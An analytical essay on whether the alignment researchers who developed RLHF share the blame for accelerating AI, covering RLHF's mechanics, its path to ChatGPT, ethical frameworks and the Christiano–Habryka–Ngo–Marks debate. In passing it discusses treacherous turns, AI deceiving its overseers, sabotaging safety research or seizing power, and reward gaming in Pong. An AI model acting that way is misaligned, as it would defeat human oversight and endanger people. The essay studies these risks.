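# Are alignment researchers responsible for the AI capabilities their techniques enable?

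## How a safety technique became part of ChatGPT, and what blame would require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom feared that powerful AI systems would pursue goals nobody intended, got it to work with modern neural networks in 2017. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI. People who share that fear have since argued over whether the researchers are partly to blame for the faster pace of AI development.

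The argument is largely among colleagues. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, published a defence of the work in 2023. The critics include Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong; Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI; and writers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who hold that building superintelligence with current methods would probably be fatal. There are three separate questions: what the work caused, whether it was justified by what its authors knew at the time, and whether they have since accounted for it honestly. Someone could consistently think that the work did real damage, that it was a sensible bet in 2017, and that the later explanations have been evasive.

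Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people want, and capabilities are what a system can do. RLHF is hard to classify as one or the other, because a model that does what its user asks is also a model that more people will pay for.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict text by continuing web pages, and nothing in that training favours following an instruction over, say, adding three more like it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further to imitate example answers, here supplied by about 40 contractors. A developer could stop there, and much of the later dispute is about how good the product would have been if OpenAI had.

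In the next step of RLHF, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a contractor ranks them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The developer then trains a second network, called a reward model, on these judgements. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single numerical score, $r(x,y)$. The training assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

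$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula predicts that a contractor will choose A about 82% of the time. If the contractor chooses A, the training loss is small ($-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$). If the contractor chooses B, the loss is much larger ($-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.70$), and training adjusts the two scores to better match that choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this method to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

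The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers, so the method requires only a modest amount of human labour. But the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a system that trains against it hard enough will find outputs that score well but that no person would want. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem in the video game Pong. When they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept volleying. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent changed.

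The language-model work added a penalty for drifting from the original. Write $\pi_0$ for the model after supervised fine-tuning and $\pi$ for the model in training. The quantity to maximise is then

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Say that training has made answer A twenty times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and A is worth 1.7 instead of 2.0. A bizarre answer that the original model would almost never have written costs far more.

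The reinforcement learning stage had made the model worse on some standard benchmarks, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They set out to reduce this loss, and removed most of it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. This matters for the dispute because companies are reluctant to adopt a method that makes a model safer but less capable.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

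In the 2017 experiments, which did not involve language, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, although the agent never saw the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula.

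Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI (Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) and three at DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company). The paper's introduction gives both a safety motive and a capabilities motive. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of systems whose objectives differ from ours, and presents communicating human goals to these systems as a step towards addressing that danger. It also expresses the hope that removing the need for a hand-written reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

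The idea of RLHF predates the work of Christiano and colleagues, who list ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They say that others had already considered their basic approach, and describe their contribution as scaling it up to deep learning. Other groups were meanwhile using human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation. This history suggests that RLHF would eventually have arrived without the safety researchers, but it doesn't show how soon.

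The most detailed account of what came next is Ngo (2026). *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to advance the capabilities they feared. Ngo, who has turned against the whole enterprise, joined DeepMind in 2018 and was at OpenAI from 2021, and he includes himself in the criticism. The published papers mostly support his account where they cover the same events. RLHF moved from toy environments to language models through a series of papers that ended in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trace the same lineage, from work in 2019 on continuing text in a given style and on summarising to a larger summarisation study in 2020 by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues. InstructGPT took its reward-model loss, its reinforcement learning set-up and its close supervision of contractors from the 2020 study.

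Ngo writes that alignment researchers at all three companies first scaled up language models and then added RLHF. But at OpenAI the two overlapped, since the first RLHF work on language came out in 2019, a year before GPT-3. Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and pushed the scaling from GPT-2 to GPT-3, justified it partly by the needs of alignment research. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for people to give it feedback and talk with it about values. Christiano, as Ngo understands it, opposed that scaling inside the company and saw RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided.

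InstructGPT, released in early 2022, was a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team, and Leike, by then at OpenAI, was one of its two leads. Contractors preferred its outputs to those of a plain GPT-3 a hundred times its size. The paper discusses making models helpful, honest and harmless, but the data came largely from prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into a test interface for the company's models. When a user's request conflicted with avoiding harm, the team had its contractors put helpfulness first during training and left the harder design decisions for later. In the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. These choices suggest that the team cared about safety and was also building something for users.

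ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, which a team under John Schulman was working on in 2021. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for the field, but he worked mainly on reinforcement learning and had led the development of the algorithm that InstructGPT used. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, on the reasoning that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Ngo says this was enough to bring in several researchers with alignment motives, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. This part of the history rests on the word of Ngo and an unnamed colleague. Schulman, Hilton and Wu are all listed as authors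 on the InstructGPT paper, which fits this account but doesn't show how much either project contributed to ChatGPT.

DeepMind and Anthropic were also building assistants of this kind. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on both safety and language models at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and in 2020 started its first large language model, Gopher, with Jack Rae. Irving then led the work on Sparrow, a dialogue model that DeepMind trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected it to fail. Ngo quotes him as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic, which Amodei founded with other former OpenAI staff, described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment in its first paper, and reported training one with RLHF in a later paper. Ngo complains that Anthropic built an assistant in order to have something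 to align. Ouyang and colleagues similarly describe the first paper as proposing assistants as a testbed. Anthropic did hold back its chatbot, Claude, until after ChatGPT was released, and Ngo gives it credit for that.

Three companies reached roughly the same product within about a year, and at each of them people with safety motives led or shaped the work. Many of these people knew one another. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had left OpenAI for Anthropic by the time the paper came out.

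### Causing harm and being to blame for it

This history doesn't settle who is to blame, because a person can help cause a harm without being to blame for it. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) argues that blame requires some causal link to the harm, but that we don't hold people responsible for everything they help to cause. We hold them responsible for what they intend and for some side effects. Douglas uses two categories from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg to sort the blameworthy side effects. A person is reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without noticing but should have noticed. Suppose someone burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads. They were negligent if they never thought about how to control it, and reckless if they saw the danger and lit the match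 anyway.

Both charges require a risk that was foreseeable and unjustified, not just a bad outcome. Speeding through a city is dangerous whether the driver is taking an injured person to hospital or having fun, but only the driver having fun does wrong. Douglas asks scientists to weigh the possible harms and benefits of what they are about to learn, and to act so that the benefits outweigh the harms. The search for truth does not excuse them from this, and they cannot leave it to outsiders unless they give those outsiders a say in every decision. Douglas still expects the great majority of research to go ahead.

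How much foresight can we demand? Douglas's test is what a reasonable person in the same position would have seen, and she thinks it easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because they work in close communities that discuss the implications of their work all the time. One can look up what the colleagues were saying. For RLHF that record points in more than one direction:

- The 2017 paper itself expected the method to widen the uses of machine learning.
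- A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on Ngo's post, recalls telling the people on WebGPT at the time that their safety rationale was obviously poor.
- Other commenters there report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and about as severe a critic of AI companies as exists, liked the 2020 summarisation paper, chiefly because its authors had seen that the method breaks down under too much optimisation and had measured how much. Ngo replied that this moved him somewhat towards thinking the work a reasonable bet when it was made.

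Blame also depends on what exactly someone should have foreseen. RLHF's inventors foresaw that it would make models more useful, and said so in writing. The prediction that a free chatbot would set off an investment race is much more specific, and a critic who relies on it needs evidence that a careful person could have made it in 2017, in 2020, or at least by the autumn of 2022. The answer may differ by date and by person. Irving, for one, later wrote that safety work inside AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI", and had hoped that the first effect would outweigh the second. Someone who saw the risk should be judged on whether they weighed it soundly, rather than accused of negligence.

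Another excuse is that someone else would have published the method anyway. Douglas does not discuss this excuse, but it has a limited place in her framework. If a rival would have published the same method six months later, the researcher's decision added only six months of risk, which a smaller benefit might justify. But the benefit also shrinks, since the rival would have delivered most of it too. And a researcher who never considered the risk was still careless, even if they later learn that a rival was about to publish.

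In 1973 Bernard Williams described a case that bears directly on this excuse. George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will advance the research faster. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept, because he could support his family and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He thought this reasoning treats George only as a means to an outcome and ignores that the work would be his, done every day against his deepest beliefs. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. *Preliminary objection to Williams*, an unsigned web essay on the case, takes the point to be that George may find himself unable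 to do the work, and that an impartial view of the outcomes cannot account for that kind of inability.

If Williams is right, the fact that a keener rival would take the job does not settle what George should do. This defends a person who refuses, but it does not show that a person who accepts is to blame, as some critics of the AI companies might want. George thinks the research is wrong, whereas most of those who built RLHF thought their work was good, so doing it did not betray their convictions. His case is closer to that of a safety researcher who believes that the company's products are making the world more dangerous and who stays because a replacement would care less.

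The rival also differs from the one in Williams's story, who has no scruples. Ngo observes that in 2022 the people most likely to launch something like ChatGPT, if OpenAI's team had not, were other researchers with alignment motives, who were justifying their own work in the same way. If each George takes the job because the next George would, the excuse is true for each of them but fails for the group, which could have refused together. How far this applies depends on how close researchers without such motives were to launching something similar. Douglas later allowed for this kind of case in *The moral terrain of science* (2014), which separates the responsibilities of an individual scientist from those of the community.

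Honesty after the fact needs its own standard, and Douglas's 2003 paper offers a less contested one. Besides the duties everyone has, scientists have duties that come with their role, which hardly any scientist disputes. They must report their data honestly, answer valid criticism, and not ignore evidence against their views for years. These duties apply equally to a researcher whose original decision was entirely justified and to one whose decision was reckless.

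## The defence that RLHF research was worth its side effects

Christiano posted his defence in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. In it he gives his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, which he says he still stands behind. He begins with beliefs he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it on people's judgements of how much they would like the consequences of its actions, perhaps with other AI systems helping them judge. He contrasted this with trying to write human values as a formula.

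Christiano expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble for two reasons. People often can't tell what an action will lead to, and an AI system might behave well until it can overpower its overseers and then turn on them, which is called a treacherous turn. By then it may be too late to correct anything. He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research. Either way, he thought many of the fixes would still involve training on expensive human judgements.

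Christiano predicted that disagreements about RLHF would come down to these beliefs. He agreed that a first step along the approach would be worth very little if the whole approach can't work, and that this would be a powerful argument against him, but he didn't accept that it can't work. He thought the existing arguments make it plausible that AI systems will learn to deceive their overseers despite simple countermeasures, but can't justify putting the chance at 90% rather than 50%.

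### RLHF as a stepping stone

Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to remove the mundane objection so that people would start working on the deeper problems.

The methods he hoped to reach all depend on training a model with feedback from a slow and expensive judge. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants, and a new model learns to match the combined answer. A team that can't train a model with plain human ratings has little hope of training one with these more elaborate methods.

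Christiano also thought people would learn things from building RLHF that they could not learn by arguing about it. If nobody has built RLHF or seen a speculative problem, few researchers will care that RLHF would fail to fix it. Engineers also learn to make complicated methods work by taking small steps. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky dismisses plans as too complicated when some of them are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. An alignment field that avoided everything useful to AI companies might do no engineering.

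Christiano says he planned from the start to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He says both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. If his memory is right, he already saw RLHF as a stepping stone in 2017 and didn't come up with that argument later as an excuse.

Christiano's plan went less well than he hoped. He conceded in the comments on his post that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller members of the GPT-3 family, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suit small models. Christiano called this the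 most compelling argument he knew against the work having had much impact. Ngo is harsher, writing in *What just happened?* that to a first approximation the next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled scalable oversight inside OpenAI, and neither got very far.

The forecast about model size was wrong, so the 2017 decision lost much of its intended benefit. That doesn't make the decision unreasonable, since nobody had yet trained a model like GPT-3.

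### What Christiano thought it cost

Christiano thought the effect on capabilities was small. He wrote that RLHF hardly mattered to companies' revenue at the time because supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well, which Habryka and others dispute. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone would build it. He added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and that extra people add less and less to research that many others are already doing. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn the presumption that the effect is small.

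In a footnote that he added long afterwards, he made what he called wild guesses about his own share. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably made him one of the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten. He guessed that it might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He added that it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant.

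One critic tried to use Christiano's point about replaceability against him, arguing that the work achieved nothing if others would have built RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most science only makes things happen sooner, and that doing so still matters. That seems right, but the defence then depends on what alignment researchers did with the time they gained, and his concession about model size weakens that part of the case.

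He also found something perverse in slowing AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He answered the worry that RLHF hides problems instead of fixing them by saying that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak overseers. He also argued that companies without RLHF would try a thousand other hacks before looking for a deep solution.

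Christiano still did not treat progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. He wrote that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. The work he favoured included training models to answer correctly where human judges can't easily tell what is correct, and finding cases where a model seems to have information that it doesn't give its users. He also wanted to produce treacherous turns deliberately in weak systems. The same critic likened this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano saw no added danger in a weak AI overpowering a weak overseer. He accepted a case for outside oversight of riskier experiments, because researchers grow attached to their work and the people who choose to run such experiments are the least worried about them.

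In his most important concession, a single sentence in the comments, he wrote that the big argument that safety researchers did harm comes from their involvement in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff". He didn't say he accepted the argument, only that it was the more interesting disagreement. But it limits what his post can show, because the same circle of people at OpenAI worked on both, and a successful defence of RLHF would not justify their part in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

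### The overhang argument

Christiano had one argument that would also cover language models. He argued that if safety researchers hold AI back, people will underestimate it for longer and spending will stay low. This would create an overhang, which is unused room for rapid progress, such as idle computing power. Expectations and spending would then catch up in a rush. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to scale up suddenly.

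Suppose that models become worth studying for dangerous behaviour when developers train them with 100 units of computing power, and become dangerous at 1,600. Suppose also that the world has 100 units in 2024 and the supply doubles every year. In one timeline, developers use the full supply from the start. In the other, they ignore AI until 2029, when a surprising product gets their attention, and they then need only a year to start using all the available hardware.

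| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Models worth studying | 2024 | 2029 |
| Dangerous models | 2028 | 2030 |
| Years of research on weak models only | 0 | 5 |
| Years of research on strong models | 4 | 1 |

The late start delays danger by two years, but researchers lose three of the four years they would have had to study strong models. If a year with strong models is worth 1 and a year with weak models is worth $w$, the early start is worth 4 and the late start is worth $1 + 5w$, so the late start is better only if $w$ is above 0.6. Christiano expects the great majority of useful safety work to happen when the systems are close to posing a risk, which implies a low $w$. Even so, he claimed only that overhangs cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

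The example assumes that hardware arrives at the same rate whatever AI developers do. If early success attracts money and the supply doubles every six months, starting early leads to danger in 2026 and leaves only two years with strong models. Starting late is then better whenever $w$ is above 0.2. Recent spending looks more like the second case. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that growth came from taking a larger share of existing hardware, but Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power. So early progress seems to have attracted much new hardware without using up the spare capacity.

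Ngo complains in *What just happened?* that people could use the overhang argument to justify speeding up almost anything. Each person would pick an input to AI progress, such as algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assume that some other input would limit progress later. If safety researchers speed up all of them, no input is left to limit progress. He remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would ease a hardware overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made any overhang larger.

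Ngo's other objection concerns a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the software behind AI and so become better at improving it. If this can happen, using up spare hardware early did little to prevent a sudden jump and brought its starting point closer. Ngo doesn't expect it to happen, but he argues that many people who relied on the overhang argument, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously and can't easily hold both views.

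A commenter on Ngo's post replied that the argument was for a slower intelligence explosion, not a later one. In the commenter's view, the speed of progress at each level of capability matters because governments and researchers will get the most done when nearly dangerous systems exist. If those systems arrive early, there will be fewer chips, which would slow even an explosion driven by software, since it needs chips to run experiments.

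### How far computing power still limits progress

This reply works only if AI research needs a lot of computing power, and most of the 2026 evidence says that it does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on research labour $L$ and computing power for research $C$:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

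With the same labour and a tenth of the computing power, progress would be about 35% as fast ($10^{-0.45} \approx 0.35$). It would be slower still if the labour came from AI systems that had to share the same chips. The evaluation organisation METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli finds that the share falls below half after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to give its faster researchers.

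*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. These estimates come from models or informed guesses, but they suggest that AI progress still depends heavily on hardware.

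The evidence from Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the overhang argument. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. If models that good need so little computing power, developers could probably apply the same methods on a much larger scale, which is the kind of overhang that early progress was supposed to remove.

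Another commenter on *What just happened?* accepted that less hardware means a slower explosion, but thought that AI would probably start to drive its own improvement in the next two or three years, just as investment in hardware grows fastest. If so, the early start put the critical period at nearly the worst possible time. The reply about speed seems correct in principle, but it is doubtful that the world has received the slower transition it describes.

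### Marks's defence in 2026

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave up the overhang arguments altogether in August 2026. In a comment on *What just happened?*, he called them "bad or half-baked in retrospect" but still defended most of Christiano's other reasons.

Christiano thinks good science tries the simple method first. If OpenAI had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, and the resulting model had done well, nobody could have said whether the debate had helped or whether any training on human judgements would have done the same. This is a good reason to build RLHF in a laboratory, but a weaker reason to make it ready for products, which is how Christiano describes his team's follow-up work. Marks argues that practical use shows which findings in alignment research are real, and he would probably say the same of RLHF.

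He also thinks good alignment research will inevitably help AI companies sell their products, since many of those products' most visible faults are alignment faults. Showing that RLHF sped up capabilities therefore doesn't settle whether it did more harm than good. Marks accepted that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and said he would have to change it if theirs had made things worse.

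He doubts that it did, because today's models could be much worse. They could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful on tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as investigating why another AI system misbehaved. Marks thinks all of this is probably due in large part to the decision to build AI out of language models. If so, it partly answers the charge that Christiano found more interesting than the one about RLHF.

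Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. Marks granted that one has to separate luck from the results of safety work, but neither tried to do so in any detail. A commenter also pointed out that companies can't sell badly behaved models for long without facing lawsuits or regulation. Without alignment work, today's models might have been worse, but companies would also have released fewer of them and had less money to build the next ones, a delay that Marks's comparison leaves out.

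His case for continuing rests on a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. The plan works only if no generation seizes power or sabotages the research, and each is capable enough to help. So small improvements in current models matter a great deal. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a model is to taking over, so the plan would appear to be working until it failed.

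Marks compared his position to that of an engineer who works on weapons targeting in the hope of sparing civilians, knowing that the army will also fight more effectively. One way he judges his research is by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have it. He has been publishing less of it lately, partly because some of it would also make competitors' models more valuable, and he says this may be a bad sign.

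## The critics' case that safety researchers share the blame

Christiano's defence depends on RLHF having added little to what AI companies could sell. Habryka challenged this in the comments under Christiano's post. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only thing that set it apart from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

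Habryka also said he had warned people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI products. As he remembers it, Christiano thought this unlikely because, if it were true, researchers who cared only about capabilities would already have been working on RLHF. Habryka said he might have the details wrong. If he has them right, at least one of RLHF's inventors considered the commercial risk before ChatGPT came out and had a reason for rejecting it, which isn't negligence. But the reason was weak, because most machine learning researchers had once dismissed training on human judgements as impractical, and RLHF proved them wrong. Their lack of interest was therefore poor evidence that RLHF had no commercial value.

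### From billions of dollars to weeks

Habryka defended the $10 billion figure with rough guesses. He put AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting startups and spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of particular products explained about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for only 8% to 20% of this amount to reach $10 billion. He thought that share was reasonable because ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product of recent years.

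Christiano first objected that people could make similar claims for GPT-3, Google's leadership or the existence of OpenAI, and that all these effects would add up to far more than the whole. He later noted a flaw in his objection, which is that independent causes add up by their variances, not their effects. If yearly investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred causes can each contribute a standard deviation of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter gave a simpler example. If a company would not exist without both of its founders, each can be credited with 100% of it, so their contributions add up to 200%. The same holds for blame, so the role of Google's leaders in the race does not cancel the role of RLHF.

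Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner this would bring powerful AI. If investment doubles every year, a lasting rise of 2% puts it about a week and a half ahead of schedule, and a rise of 5% nearly four weeks ahead. AI progress would move ahead by less than that, because it also depends on things money can't quickly buy, such as skilled people. Christiano guessed that the extra money would bring powerful AI one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the rise lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole.

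Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so the multiplier alone could explain most of their disagreement. Habryka said he was very unsure of the multiplier.

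Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which by his figures comes to at least four to eight weeks. Half of Christiano's estimate of that effect would be two weeks at most, and Christiano would not have attributed as much as half to RLHF.

Both men wrote in early 2023, before most of the AI investment boom. According to *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT caused even a modest part of that, both estimates may be too low. But Christiano thought GPT-4 would have made people take notice anyway, and OpenAI released it only about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT can't have brought the boom forward by much more than that. However, OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so this argument limits the blame for releasing ChatGPT but not for RLHF.

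### What RLHF added to the product

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka replied that good example conversations would have been much harder to produce, and that developers would have had less control over what the model said. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been their offensive or controversial answers, while Christiano thought it was that the underlying models were far weaker.

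Two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022 allow a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model's own answers that people had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had run small Turing tests on 002 and found its conversation unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the day it came out.

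This evidence favours Christiano, but it is weak. OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models, and it trained ChatGPT specifically for conversation. The older model also learned from human ratings, but without reinforcement learning. So the comparison suggests OpenAI could have used a simpler method, but not that it could have done without human feedback.

Ngo relies on InstructGPT instead. He quotes OpenAI's finding that contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, but wrongly adds in brackets that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The finding is about plain GPT-3. The chart Ngo cites does include the large supervised model, as the baseline for comparing all the others. The paper did find that contractors preferred RLHF models to supervised models of the same size, which supports Ngo's point less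 strongly.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, raised another problem with the result. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please contractors and then asked contractors to judge it, so the score probably overstates how useful the model was to anyone else. The InstructGPT team had partly guarded against this by also using judges who had supplied no training data, and their preferences were similar to those of the other judges. Ngo first wrote that the objection didn't change his point much, but in the comments he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

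Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, gave the critics a more vivid example. Its answers were erratic and sometimes hostile. Habryka thought Microsoft had used the next best method after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and ended up with a product that made no economic sense. But his account of Sydney's training relied on guesses by the writer Gwern, who also thought Microsoft had trained it badly. A commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka agreed that poor data might explain the difference, but was sceptical enough to offer a bet. Three years later, Ngo stated without qualification that Sydney had not been trained with RLHF.

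Still, average quality may be the wrong measure, as Sydney suggests. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people has to worry about its worst answers, especially when some users are trying to provoke them. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, the comparisons between 002 and 003 would mostly miss the benefit. Character.AI is a counterexample. Its chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely mainly on examples of role-play, although its developers may have used RLHF as well.

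The model underneath ChatGPT had improved a great deal since GPT-3, so Habryka was wrong that RLHF was almost the only difference between the two. But Christiano's claim that imitation would have done nearly as well is unproven, and Hassabis came to think that a real chatbot needed RLHF. RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably easier to sell. Habryka's figure of at least half is possible, but nobody has evidence precise enough to support it.

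### Who else would have built it

The blame also depends on how soon someone else would have done the same. Habryka claimed that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. But he overlooked DeepMind, which had trained Sparrow with RLHF before ChatGPT came out. He also remembered the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a year and a half, when it was nearly two and a half years, so other labs had longer to act than he thought.

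Christiano answered that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who wanted to make useful things, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial obstacle, but Christiano doubted this. Sparrow doesn't settle the matter either, because Irving, who led the work, was also a safety researcher.

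LaMDA is a better test, because Google had built it into a fluent chatbot without RLHF by early 2022. But Google had not opened it to the general public when ChatGPT came out. The missing step may have been the decision to release a product, which Christiano said people could reasonably see as "really destructive". OpenAI made that decision in 2022, after Christiano's work on RLHF had ended in 2020.

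### Better products without safer AI

Writers close to MIRI have a different complaint: they think RLHF left the hard part of alignment untouched. This objection would stand even if RLHF had earned companies very little. In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Christiano has described some MIRI researchers as believing that aligning AI built with current methods is probably infeasible, and that people need to understand intelligence far more deeply first. Anyone who believes this will see almost no safety benefit from RLHF to offset even a few weeks of acceleration.

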